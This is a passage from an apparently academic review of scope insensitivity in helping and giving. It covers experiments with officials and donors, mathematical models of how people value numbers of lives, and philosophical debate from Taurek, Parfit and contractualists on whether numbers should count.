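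The most informative test is in Toma and Bell's *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (2024). They recruited US government employees whose work involves evidence about public programmes. In the 2022 working-paper version, 191 people from 22 agencies each read about six invented programmes. Three bullet points gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme changed something that matters in itself (such as enrolling in a health group) or only a step towards it (such as clicking on an advertisement for one). Multiplying these gave the programme's impact, and the best version of each programme had a thousand times the impact of the worst. The officials picked the highest cost at which each programme would still be worth funding, on a scale from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

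They also judged some programmes with one of two aids. The first showed a strong and a weak version of the same programme side by side. The second, an impact calculator, turned each possible price into an annual cost per person helped, a figure anyone could have worked out from the bullet points.

| | Exponent for impact | Extra money for a thousandfold increase in impact |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | about 10 times |
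| Officials, with calculator | 0.53 | nearly 40 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | about 60 times |
| General public, no aid | 0.21 | about 4 times |
| General public, both aids together | 0.60 | about 65 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. The officials' exponent for the number of people reached alone was only 0.24, so they would pay about 73% more for a programme that reached ten times as many people. The gap between the officials and the 500 members of the public could be due to chance, but both groups became much more sensitive to scope when they had help.

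These programmes had no faces, stories or photographs, and the people judging them were used to reading evidence, so strong feeling about a typical victim can't be the main reason for their weak response. The difficulty of the task can be, and several other findings support this explanation. Officials who were more confident in their answers responded more to impact, as did members of the public who were better with numbers, while taking longer over the task made no difference. These are only correlations. The evidence from the aids is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random.

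A wish to look consistent is less likely to explain the calculator's effect, because the calculator worked with a single programme on the screen. But the calculator might have acted as a hint, since showing people the cost per person helped also suggests that this is the right thing to look at.

The aids raised sensitivity because officials using them offered less for weak programmes and about the same for strong ones. If donors react the same way, showing them two appeals side by side will reduce what they give to the smaller cause without raising more for the larger one. Officials using the side-by-side format could also tell which version was better, but not by how much. They valued the best version clearly above the rest but distinguished much less among the others, which still differed in impact by up to a hundredfold. Officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive when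 they next judged a programme without one.

Even with both aids, the exponent is 0.6, well short of 1. Some of the remaining insensitivity may be a matter of preference. As Toma and Bell point out, officials might value launching a new programme for its own sake, whatever its size. The programmes were hypothetical, and only 13% of the officials invited took part, so the exact figures may not carry over to real budgets.

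### Where the accounts disagree

The explanations overlap considerably, so if donations stay about the same as the number of victims grows, that supports most of them. They differ in what they predict would change this pattern.

| Change | Predictions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Take out pictures and stories | Feeling: the response to numbers becomes much stronger. Evaluability: it stays weak. | Weak among officials reading bullet points |
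| Remove the prospect of a request for money | Avoidance: compassion for larger groups rises. Prototype: no change. | Rose in 2011, but not in the much larger retest |
| Add victims whom the gift can't reach | Impact: people help less. Prototype: no change. | Less help for the larger refugee camp; for storks, only among non-environmentalists |
| Describe the same victims as a unit | Unity: people help more. Evaluability: no change. | Helped in small studies |
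| Make the number easier to judge | Evaluability: the response to numbers becomes stronger. Avoidance: no reason for a change. | Stronger with both of Toma and Bell's aids |

Evaluability is the best-supported explanation. It has the largest effects in a randomised experiment, on two different groups of people, and it explains the only well-established pattern. Judgement by prototype complements it, since people who can't judge a number need something else to go on, and a typical victim is the obvious candidate. Perceived impact is probably also real, but it applies to a different situation, where more people are in need but no more are helped. Motivated avoidance and the idea that only individuals trigger feelings were mainly attempts to explain a fall in compassion, but the retest of Cameron and Payne found a rise.

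The comparison in the first row is indirect, because the officials had no emotional version to judge. A direct test would show people one panda or four, as photographs or as dots, and tell half of them how many pandas a typical project saves. If emotion keeps people from taking the number into account, this information should have little effect on those who see photographs. It should make both the photograph and dot groups more sensitive to the number if the problem is that the number is hard to judge.

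If avoidance explains the effect, people who want to protect themselves from feeling too much might also skip an appeal altogether. Experiments that require people to read the appeal can't test this. Shaw, Batson and Todd let people choose between a more and a less moving appeal. Offering the same choice between an appeal about one child and one about eight would show whether larger groups put people off before they start reading. A charity could run that test by sending an email with two different subject lines and counting who opens each version.

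## Which equations describe these patterns?

An explanation in words usually predicts only whether giving will rise or fall. An equation also predicts by how much, which makes it easier to see where two explanations differ. The simplest equation for scope insensitivity gives the value of helping *n* people as

*V* = *k* × *n*^*a*

Here *k* is the value of helping one person and *a* is the sensitivity exponent. Two averages are enough to calculate *a*. In the bird survey, the average offer rose from $80 to $88 for a hundred times as many birds. Dividing one offer by the other removes *k*:

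88 / 80 = 100^*a*, so *a* = ln(1.1) / ln(100) = 0.0953 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

The exponent is −0.01 between 2,000 and 20,000 birds and about 0.05 between 20,000 and 200,000. Answers varied so widely that this difference could easily be due to chance. The median offer was $25 in every version, which gives an exponent of zero.

Putting *a* back into the equation gives a *k* of about $68, so the fitted curve implies that the average household would pay $68 a year to save a single bird and only $20 more to save the other 199,999. Nobody asked about a single bird, and the true answer is surely lower. The exponent describes the range of numbers that people saw and can be badly wrong outside it.

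### Curves for the value of lives

The power curve comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli. In the 19th century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if the change exceeds a fixed percentage of it, so more must be added to a heavier weight before people notice. Gustav Fechner therefore proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted better, usually with an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) applied the same idea to lives at risk.

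A logarithmic curve for the birds would add about $4 to the average offer for each tenfold increase in their number. When the exponent is this small, this curve is almost indistinguishable from the power curve. For all 8.5 million waterfowl in the region, the power curve predicts an average offer of $95.10 and the logarithmic curve predicts $94.50. Individual answers had a standard deviation of more than $130, so a survey would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect the difference.

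Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, compares two curves for how people ought to value lives with two for how they do. If every life counts equally, value rises in a straight line with the number of lives at stake (*a* = 1). It could also rise faster, because a loss large enough to destroy a community may be worse than the sum of its deaths. Slovic argues that people's responses follow either the flattening psychophysical curve or one that peaks at a single victim, starts to fall at the second and eventually collapses.

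None of these curves includes the number of people in need, *N*. The simplest one that does is proportional:

*V* = *k* × *n* / *N*

Slovic describes a study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues that allows a rough test. People said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. The second answer is higher than the 9,000 we would expect if people cared only about the number saved, but lower than the 174,000 we would expect if they cared only about the proportion, which was 60% in the smaller group.

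At least two equations fit these medians. In one, people divide the number saved by a power of the number at risk:

*V* = *k* × *n* / *N*^*b*, with *b* = ln(100,000 / 9,000) / ln(290,000 / 15,000) ≈ 0.81

A *b* of 0 would mean that only the number matters, and a *b* of 1 that only the proportion does. The other describes psychophysical numbing, where proportions play no role and people value the fall in how bad the threat feels:

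*V* = *N*^*a* − (*N* − *n*)^*a*

With *a* at about 0.24, saving 9,000 of 15,000 and saving 100,000 of 290,000 both have a value of about 1.98. The two equations make similar predictions even well outside the data. If 1.5 million people were at risk, the required number of lives saved would be about 380,000 under one equation and about 370,000 under the other. Each equation has one adjustable number and was fitted to only two medians, so the good fit is not evidence for either. Respondents may also have taken the population as a hint about what a good institute could achieve.

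In another study, Slovic and colleagues asked students to rate their support for airport safety equipment. Students who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives supported it more strongly than those who read that it would save 150 lives. Even at 85%, or about 128 lives, support was higher than for 150 lives. A curve that depends only on *n* and never falls can't explain this. The proportional equation can't fully explain it either, because a reader who sees only "150 lives" has no *N* to divide by. The equation needs an extra assumption about how people respond when they aren't given a total.

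There are even fewer data for the collapsing curve. A power curve through the two averages from the Swedish experiment with real coins (24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two) has an exponent of −0.19 and predicts about 17 kronor for eight children. An exponential curve through the same points, which falls 12% with each extra child, predicts about 10. Data from only two group sizes can't show whether compassion fades slowly or collapses, even if the fall from one child to two is real.

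A curve that peaks at one victim also wrongly predicts that people choosing directly between one victim and several will favor the one. Slovic reports that when Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between donating to one of eight sick children and donating to the other seven, 69% chose the seven. At best, the collapse curve describes how people respond to one appeal at a time, and a general model would need different exponents for separate and joint evaluation.

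### How much does a group count?

A value curve leaves out what helping costs the giver. Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, estimated how people trade off keeping money against giving it to groups of different sizes. In a laboratory, 120 people each made 24 choices, one of which was picked at random and counted for real money. In a typical choice, a person divided 60 tokens, each worth 20 cents if kept or 10 cents to each of two other people if passed on. The number of recipients ranged from one to nine, and the value of a token also varied.

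The equation for a person's satisfaction, *u*, is

*u* = [ *s* × *X*^*r* + (1 − *s*) × (*n*^*a* × *Y*)^*r* ]^(1/*r*)

Here *X* is the money the giver keeps, *Y* is the money each recipient gets and *n* is the number of recipients. The weight *s* measures how much givers favour themselves, and *r* measures how willing they are to trade one side's money for the other's. At *r* = 1 they always trade at the same rate, and at lower values they want more balance. As before, *a* is the sensitivity exponent. At *a* = 1 givers care about the total that recipients get, and at *a* = 0 they care only about the amount per person.

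Across everyone's choices, *s* was 0.70, *r* was about 0.41 and *a* was 0.68. The margin of error on *a* runs from about 0.50 to 0.85, so the average giver responded to the number of recipients, but less than proportionally. A dollar for each of two people was worth as much to the giver as $1.60 for one person. Four one-dollar gifts were worth 2.55 single gifts and five were worth 2.97, so the fifth dollar counted for 42 cents. Andreoni extends the curve far beyond the experiment and calculates that the 101st dollar would count for 15 cents.

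People vary widely around the average. Andreoni fitted the equation separately to each of the 109 participants who gave anything. The best-fitting exponent was 0 for 25% of them, 1 for 17%, and in between for the other 58%.

An equation can describe people's choices only if those choices are consistent enough. About 70% of the participants never contradicted themselves in 24 choices, for at least one value of *a*. When Andreoni simulated people who chose at random, more than 99.6% of them contradicted themselves at least once. Most participants therefore had stable preferences about groups.

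In six of the 24 decisions, a token was worth 10 cents to the giver if kept or 10 cents to each recipient if passed. Passing a token in a larger group therefore gave the recipients more in total at the same cost to the giver.

| Number of recipients | Share of tokens passed on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 9 | 38% |

These shares average results from the experiment's two methods of matching givers with recipients. The method made no significant difference. Most of the increase came between one recipient and three. Andreoni concludes that givers spend less as a group grows, but in this experiment they spent more. The fitted equation also predicts more spending, because at an *r* of 0.41 people spend more in total on giving when it becomes cheaper.

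In *Us and Them*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014) found a much weaker response when the group bore a cost instead of receiving a gift. In their online games, 383 students in Munich chose to provide between 0 and 10 units of a good. In some games, each unit earned money for the student and for one poorer receiver but took money from every member of a group of payers. The group had 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers, and each student saw only one group size.

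Students provided about 25% less when there were three payers instead of one. After that they hardly responded to the size of the group. The average was 5.83 units with six payers and 5.68 with forty, although the total cost was almost seven times as high. In a similar game where the student had nothing to gain, the averages were 3.32 and 3.40, so selfishness can't be the whole explanation. Leaving out a factor that doesn't affect choices, Schumacher and colleagues describe this behaviour with the equation

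*u* = [ *s* × *D*^*r* + *q* × *R*^*r* + *q* × *G*(*n*) × *P*^*r* ]^(1/*r*)

*D*, *R* and *P* are the money that goes to the decider, the receiver and each payer. The weights *s* and *q* measure how much the decider cares about their own money and the receiver's. *G*(*n*) is the weight of the whole group of *n* payers compared with the receiver. It equals 1 for a single payer, rises as the first few payers are added and then levels off. If it levelled off at 2, for example, forty payers who each lost a dollar would count as much as two people would, whereas equal concern for everyone would require *G*(40) to be 40.

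Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016) found the same result with up to 32 payers in the later version of the study, *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*. In one game with 32 payers, the average decision created benefits of 11.2 and costs of 179.2. They estimate that about 65% of people are insensitive to group size in at least one kind of game. That figure is hard to reconcile with their estimates of around 40% for each of two kinds of game, with a correlation of 0.63. Two groups that overlap so much would together make up only about half of the participants.

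Schumacher and colleagues note that their results imply an exponent close to 0 for groups of three or more, far below Andreoni's 0.68. They suggest that Andreoni's participants responded more to group size because they saw several sizes and wanted to behave consistently. The difference also fits the evidence on separate and joint evaluation. But Andreoni's experiment was about giving to a group, and theirs was mostly about taking from a group, so how the sizes were presented may not explain the whole gap. Either way, an exponent estimated in one setting may not apply in another.

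### From weights to choices

Both equations describe people's preferences, but people don't always choose what they prefer. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, therefore modelled the decision itself. They scanned the brains of 51 men, each of whom made 180 choices about money for himself and an anonymous partner. Each choice was between $50 each and a proposal that gave one of them more and the other less.

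In the model, evidence for the proposal builds up until it reaches an upper limit, and the person accepts, or a lower limit, and the person refuses. At each moment the evidence changes by

*w*ₛ × (own money − 50) + *w*ₒ × (partner's money − 50) + noise

The average weights were 0.006 for a person's own money (*w*ₛ) and 0.001 for the partner's (*w*ₒ). Dividing the second by the first gives an altruistic weight of roughly 0.17, so a dollar for the partner counted as much as about 17 cents for oneself. If the proposal is $40 for oneself and $100 for the partner, the evidence drifts by 0.006 × (−10) + 0.001 × 50 = −0.01 at each step, towards refusing. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the size of the drift, so someone with these weights will sometimes accept. Hutcherson and colleagues therefore argue that some generous choices are mistakes, and they report that reward signals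 in the brain support this.

The model was fitted to half of each person's choices and used to predict the other half. Predicted and actual generosity had a correlation of 0.94 across people and, within each person, an average correlation of 0.88 across the nine types of proposal. The model also predicted response times, with correlations of 0.96 across people and 0.53 across proposals. It predicted choices least accurately when the proposal would leave the person with less than $50. This is a weakness in a model of charity, because a donation always leaves the giver with less money.

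The experiment had only one recipient, whom the participants never identified, so the model has no term for numbers or identification. But it is easy to see where they would go. The partner's part of the equation could become

*w*ₒ × (1 + *h* × *K*) × *n*^*a* × (each recipient's money − 50)

*K* is 1 if the recipient is known and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the extra weight a known recipient gets. The Pittsburgh donations suggest an *h* of about 0.26 for a family the charity has already chosen. With that value, the drift in the example changes from −0.01 to +0.003, so the person leans slightly towards accepting. Adding a second recipient instead, with Andreoni's exponent of 0.68, would change the drift to +0.02.

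The singularity effect requires another term, because *h* would have to be large for one victim and close to zero for a group. An equation with a starting level, an exponent and two values of *h* would fit the four averages from Kogut and Ritov's first study perfectly, but only because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are averages. In the large replication by Majumder and colleagues, both *h* and *a* would be close to zero.

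Recent models of altruistic choice account for some characteristics of the recipient, but not for identification. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, from 2025, adds a term for how unequal the two payments are and a constant for people who tend to accept any proposal. It estimates all the weights separately for recipients whose merit is high, low or unknown and whose need is high or low. Researchers could use the same method to compare a named recipient with an unnamed one, or one already chosen with one about to be chosen. None of the models of choice described here estimates the effect of identification, so anyone who wants an *h* has to calculate it from average donations.

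### A toll compared with remembered tolls

Other models assume that people may care about each life equally but judge numbers in a way that flattens their response. The simplest is decision by sampling, in which people judge a number by comparing it with similar numbers they remember. The psychologist Christopher Olivola applies it to deaths. Someone who hears about an earthquake compares the toll with those of disasters and wars they have recently read or talked about. The toll seems large if it is higher than most of these, whatever its absolute size. As an equation,

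*V*(*n*) = share of remembered events with fewer than *n* deaths

Suppose a person remembers ten events, with death tolls of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 400 and 10,000. A new disaster that kills 10 people exceeds six of them and scores 0.6. One that kills 100 scores 0.8, and one that kills 1,000 scores 0.9. Each tenfold increase raises the score by less, because the person remembers fewer large disasters than small ones.

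This explains the shape of the curve, which psychophysics only describes. Small disasters are much more common than large ones, and death tolls roughly follow a power law. If the share of events with more than *n* deaths is *n*^−0.5, for example, then *V* = 1 − *n*^−0.5, which is 0.68 for 10 deaths, 0.90 for 100 and 0.97 for 1,000. Because *V* can never exceed 1, people who judge tolls this way will, at high enough tolls, respond only to the fact that a disaster is among the worst they know of.

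If the account is right, changing the death tolls that people encounter should change the curve. In experiments, varying which events people saw changed their willingness to take risks in decisions about deaths. People in countries where disasters with many deaths are more common also take fewer such risks, although these countries differ in many other ways. This evidence concerns choices between certain and uncertain losses of life, not donations. The model also can't easily explain the bird survey, because most people don't remember any totals for dead waterfowl that they could compare with 20,000.

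### How noise flattens a response

In noisy coding models, people sense a number only imprecisely and combine that impression with what they expected. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford developed such a model for gambles. Applied to helping, it can produce a power curve without any decline in concern.

Suppose the true number of victims is *n*, and a person's impression of its logarithm is *x* = ln(*n*) + noise. The noise averages zero and has variance *v*. From experience, the person expects the logarithm to be around *m*, with variance *t*. The best estimate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

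estimate of ln(*n*) = (*x* / *v* + *m* / *t*) / (1 / *v* + 1 / *t*)

Multiplying the top and bottom by *v* × *t* gives

estimate of ln(*n*) = *c* × *x* + (1 − *c*) × *m*, where *c* = *t* / (*t* + *v*)

The estimate shrinks towards the expected value, and shrinks more when the impression is noisier. Averaging out the noise and converting back from logarithms gives

typical estimate of *n* = *M*^(1 − *c*) × *n*^*c*

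where *M* is the number the person expected, so that *m* = ln(*M*). The estimate follows a power curve with exponent *c*. If the noise and the expectations have equal variance, *c* is 0.5. A person who expects about 100 victims will then treat 10,000 as about 1,000, and a single victim as about 10. Someone who values every life equally but acts on these estimates will appear to have a sensitivity exponent of 0.5.

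The result depends on the amount of noise, and the amount needed to fit the bird data is implausibly large. A *c* of 0.02 would require noise with a standard deviation about seven times that of the numbers people expect. Adults who read "2,000" or "200,000" on a questionnaire are not that unsure which number they read.

Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, put most of the noise at a later step. People may know the number perfectly well but not know what it should mean for their decision. They have a rough sense of the best response and a default, which is what they would choose if they couldn't work out an answer at all. On average,

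response = *L* × best response + (1 − *L*) × default

*L* is between 0 and 1 and is lower for people who are less certain. Its formula is the same as for *c*, except that the noise is now in working out the answer. Suppose a person's best responses are $10 for a small programme and $100 for a large one, the default is $40 and *L* is 0.2. They will offer $34 for the small programme and $52 for the large one. If the large programme helps ten times as many people, the exponent appears to be 0.18, although this person's best responses are exactly proportional to the number of people helped.

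Enke and colleagues tested the idea in 30 main experiments on topics from saving to voting, with about 250 people in each. After each decision, participants said how certain they were that it was their best decision. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less certain also responded less to whatever the researchers varied. On average, the response was 33% weaker at 50% uncertainty than at 0%.

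Two of the experiments are close to scope tests. In one, people said how much society should pay for a vaccine that would prevent a given number of people from getting sick. Their answers responded 49% less to that number when they were 50% uncertain than when they were fully certain. In the other, people chose between money for themselves and a real reduction in carbon emissions, and their response to the size of the reduction was 43% weaker. These differences are only correlations, since people who care less about a cause may also think less carefully about it. They also don't show that people who are fully certain respond in proportion.

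Eight of the tasks had a correct answer that didn't depend on how much people cared. People responded too little in all eight, by amounts ranging from 9% when they estimated tax bills to 62% when they recalled news about companies. This is strong evidence that people respond too weakly to numbers in general, not just to numbers of victims. Making the stakes ten times as large in five tasks made little difference.

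A later version of *Behavioral attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2026) gives equal prominence to a finding about "simple points", where the best decision is obvious. For helping, the obvious simple point is zero, because nobody needs to think about what to pay to save no birds. Farther from zero, the decision gets harder, so people fall back on their default and respond less to further increases. Offers would then jump from nothing to a substantial sum within the first few birds and stay almost flat after that, which is roughly the pattern that produced the odd figure of $68 for a single bird.

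*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026), a review of such models, points out that the resulting biases may be the best response to an imprecise mind. If a person can't tell what 20,000 birds are worth, it is sensible to give an amount close to a typical donation.

### Different reasons for the same choices

A low exponent can therefore mean that people care less about each additional victim, or that they care equally about every victim but handle the numbers imprecisely. Suppose Ana knows exactly how many people each programme would help, and values helping *n* people at $10 × *n*^0.5. Tom would pay $1 for every person helped, but has the noisy sense of numbers described above, with 100 as the expected number and *c* = 0.5.

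| People helped | Ana would pay | Tom's typical estimate | Tom would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 10 | $10 |
| 100 | $100 | 100 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

Ana's and Tom's payments are identical on average, however many programmes they judge. Fitting *k* × *n*^*a* to their payments therefore gives a *k* of 10 and an *a* of 0.5 for both. These numbers correctly describe what Ana values, but both are wrong for Tom, who values every person equally at $1. More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without revealing that the two value people differently.

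Random choice creates a similar problem for the altruistic weight. Many models convert the difference in value between two options into the chance of choosing one of them:

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + e^(−*q* × difference))

Here *q* measures how consistently a person picks the better option. The chance of helping is 73% if helping is better by 1 and *q* is 1, but also if helping is better by 2 and *q* is 0.5. A change in how often someone helps may therefore come from a change in concern or in consistency. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, a 2026 study of brain stimulation, compares a model with the same *q* in every condition to one where *q* can differ between conditions. It also tests whether people care about the total benefit to both sides as well as each side's share.

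Researchers can estimate *q* if they observe many choices at different prices, because inconsistency makes the chance of helping change more gradually as the price rises. This assumes that *q* is the same for every choice, but *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) found, in a large set of experimental data, that the noise in people's decisions varied with what they stood to gain from making an effort and how much effort the task took.

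An experiment that distinguishes Ana from Tom has to change how people handle a number without changing what it stands for. Repeating a question after a delay is an easy first step. Tom's answers should vary because his impression of the number changes each time, while Ana's should stay the same. Changing what people expect is more informative. Tom's estimates should rise after he reads about programmes that help millions, and a wider range of examples should make him respond more strongly to differences. Ana's payments shouldn't change. Decision by sampling also predicts a shift, so researchers would need to vary the range of the examples separately from how many of them fall below the number being judged.

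Toma and Bell's experiment with government officials comes closest to this kind of test. The officials' exponent rose from 0.33 without help to 0.59 when they saw two versions of a programme side by side. If diminishing concern and noise both operate, the observed exponent is *a* × *c*, where *a* reflects concern and *c* reflects noise. If seeing both versions removed all the noise, *a* would be 0.59 and *c* would be 0.33 / 0.59, or about 0.56, so the two would contribute about equally to the weak response. The officials' concern was closer to proportional than 0.59 suggests if some noise remained, and further from proportional if the comparison pushed them to look consistent. Enke and colleagues found only mixed evidence that direct comparisons reduce the effect of uncertainty, so some noise may have remained.

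A clearer test would give participants a financial reason to value all recipients equally. Researchers could pay them a fixed fraction of the total money recipients get, minus a fraction of what the programme costs, and ask for the highest price at which each programme is worth funding. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should name a price that rises in proportion to *n*, whether or not they care about the recipients. If the exponent is still about 0.3, participants have trouble handling the numbers. If it rises to 1, and then falls again when the same people judge the same programmes without the payment, the low exponent reflects what they care about.

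## Is it a mistake to favour the few or the known?

Even if experiments showed that a low exponent reflects what people care about rather than trouble with numbers, they wouldn't show whether people ought to care in that way. That is an ethical question, and philosophers disagree about it.

### The case for adding up

The simplest argument is that if every life matters equally, and saving one person is no less important because someone else is safe too, then saving a hundred people matters a hundred times as much as saving one. With a sensitivity exponent of 0.5, the hundredth person adds only about a twentieth as much as the first. But the order of counting is arbitrary, so none of the hundred can be singled out as the hundredth.

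The argument needs both of its premises. Equality requires only that it makes no difference which people are saved, and *n*^0.5 meets that condition. The premise that the value of one rescue doesn't depend on how many others there are rules the curve out. Giving up that premise has odd results. Under the curve, a charity could make the same work ten times as valuable to a donor by splitting one appeal for a hundred people into a hundred letters for one person each. If saving one person is worth 1, the single appeal is worth 10 and the separate letters are worth 100 in total.

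Small and colleagues note that valuing lives equally is the obvious standard for utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce. By that standard, concentrating large sums on one victim is inefficient. People once gave more than $48,000 to save a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific, money that could probably have done more good elsewhere.

Another argument appeals to people's own standards. People often reject their judgement of a single option once they see it beside the alternative, as they did with the polar bears, and a judgement they would reject in this way is a poor guide to what they value. This argument works only when people change their minds. When people saw Jenni and Loewenstein's two road safety programmes side by side, about half still preferred the one that saved a larger proportion, and very few preferred the other.

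### Does anyone suffer five deaths?

The philosopher John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that numbers matter in themselves. He imagines owning a life-saving drug that six people need. One of them needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people think the owner ought to save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

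Taurek argues that if the drug were David's, he could keep it without wronging the other five, who have no claim on it. He thinks another owner could likewise give it to David, perhaps because David is a friend. But a duty to save the five wouldn't disappear because the owner liked someone else. An army doctor with a duty to treat five soldiers, for example, couldn't give their drug to a friend. Taurek concludes that the owner never had a duty to save the five.

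Taurek's deeper argument is about what makes death bad. When people say that five deaths are worse than one, he asks who they are worse for. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. He would save five valued objects from a fire rather than one, because their values add up. But he cares about people's losses because of what those losses mean to them, and no one experiences the total, just as no one has a migraine because many people have mild headaches.

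This reasoning also supports some scope insensitivity in giving. Taurek argues that if someone has no reason to accept a serious pain to spare one stranger a lesser pain, they have no reason to accept it to spare any number of strangers a lesser pain each. By the same logic, how much a donor should sacrifice depends on what each person stands to lose, not on how many people there are, so a donor who offers the same amount for eight sick children as for one is making no mistake. But this defence doesn't cover wilderness areas if people value them as they value objects, and it gives no reason to offer less for eight children than for one.

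Taurek also allows numbers to count when people share a resource. Suppose a volcano erupts on an island with 90 people at the north end and 10 at the south, and a coastguard ship can reach only one group in time. If the islanders bought the ship together without knowing where they would be, they could all have agreed to save the larger group. That policy gives each islander a 90% chance of rescue, compared with 50% from a coin toss. The captain's duty to go north then comes from the agreement. But people who had always lived in the south would have no such reason to agree.

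In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit replied that David may keep the drug because it would save his own life. A stranger who would lose nothing either way doesn't have that permission. The case of the friend is similar to David's, because losing someone you love is a heavy burden, and people can be morally excused from heavy burdens.

Parfit points out that a person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches to be worse than one migraine. If fifty people have one of those headaches each, and each is about as bad as before, there is about as much suffering in total, even though no one feels all of it. Someone might still save one person from agony instead of sparing thousands a mild pain, perhaps because they give priority to the worst-off. That priority is no reason to ignore numbers when everyone faces the same loss.

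Taurek saw the coin toss as a way of showing equal concern for each person. Parfit thought that saving the larger group showed it better: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Parfit's answer about permissions is convincing, but this argument is incomplete, because Taurek can agree that each person counts equally and still deny that their claims add up. Showing that they do requires the premise that each rescue keeps its full value however many other people are rescued.

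*Don't Count on Taurek*, a 2014 article, argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. In a simple version of the problem, Taurek would toss a coin between saving Beth and saving Carl, and also between saving Carl and saving both Beth and Dan. This seems to imply that saving Beth alone is as good as saving both Beth and Dan, which is clearly false. Taurek could answer that he tosses a coin because neither side has the stronger claim, not because the outcomes are equally good. But he admitted in a footnote that overlapping groups raise difficulties, and set them aside.

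### Certain death and small risks

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism offers a more moderate way to favour the few. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can object only on their own behalf. Contractualists therefore compare claims one person at a time. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because nobody with a headache has as strong a claim. When the strongest claims on each side are equal, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, so he would save five people over one.

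It is less clear how to compare claims when nobody knows who will be harmed. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) bases each person's claim on their prospects before the outcome is known. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and two of the possible vaccines have the same expected number of deaths.

| Vaccine | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any child |
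|---|---|---|
| Fails at random in 0.1% of cases | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Fails for 1,000 known children because of their genes | 1,000 | 100% |

A utilitarian who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer either vaccine. Frick would choose the one that fails at random, because with the other, a thousand children could object that they faced certain death, while no child given the random vaccine has an objection even a hundredth as strong. By this reasoning, the random vaccine would still be the better choice if it failed in 1% of cases, causing 10,000 expected deaths.

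Frick's argument for judging by prospects starts from what is best for a single child. Suppose a third vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The random vaccine then gives a child an expected score of 9.99, compared with 8 for the third vaccine, so someone who cared only about that child would choose the random vaccine. The same is true for each of the million children, so whoever chose the random vaccine could tell every family that it was the best choice for their child.

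Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on information. Suppose tests have identified the thousand children whom the second vaccine can't protect, but a computer fault erases the results. As far as anyone knows, each child now faces a 0.1% risk, so on Frick's view this vaccine is as acceptable as the random one. If a technician recovered the records, it would become unacceptable, although the same children would die either way.

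In another of Rüger's examples, a villain will either kill one of 26 hostages or disfigure the other 25, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you know that Zeta would die, under contractualism you should protect her. If nobody knows who would die, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he injures 25. On Frick's view, you may then let the villain kill one hostage, so many minor injuries outweigh a death, which is the result contractualists wanted to prevent.

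Frick also accepts a limit. Suppose a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped underground, or spend the same money cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because his claim is much stronger than any other miner's. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average. Frick concedes that the view "goes too far" in such cases, and that the total loss of life should also count.

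The Petrie-Flom Center's *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, includes chapters on both sides. Eyal doubts that concentrating a risk on fewer people makes it morally worse. In his chapter, Michael Otsuka supports an alternative that Rüger also favours, which is to consider how likely it is that somebody will die, not only each person's risk. The random vaccine will almost certainly fail at least one child, so on this approach its advantage over the second vaccine largely disappears. Tomi Francis criticises both approaches, arguing that judging by prospects gives too much priority to identified people, and that judging by outcomes fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss.

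*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) gives contractualists who judge by outcomes a different reason to favour identified people. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers once at someone, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Each choice has the same chance of killing someone. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may be empty. The argument seems to hold even if the box might contain a hundred people, and Zameska accepts that this may count against contractualism itself.

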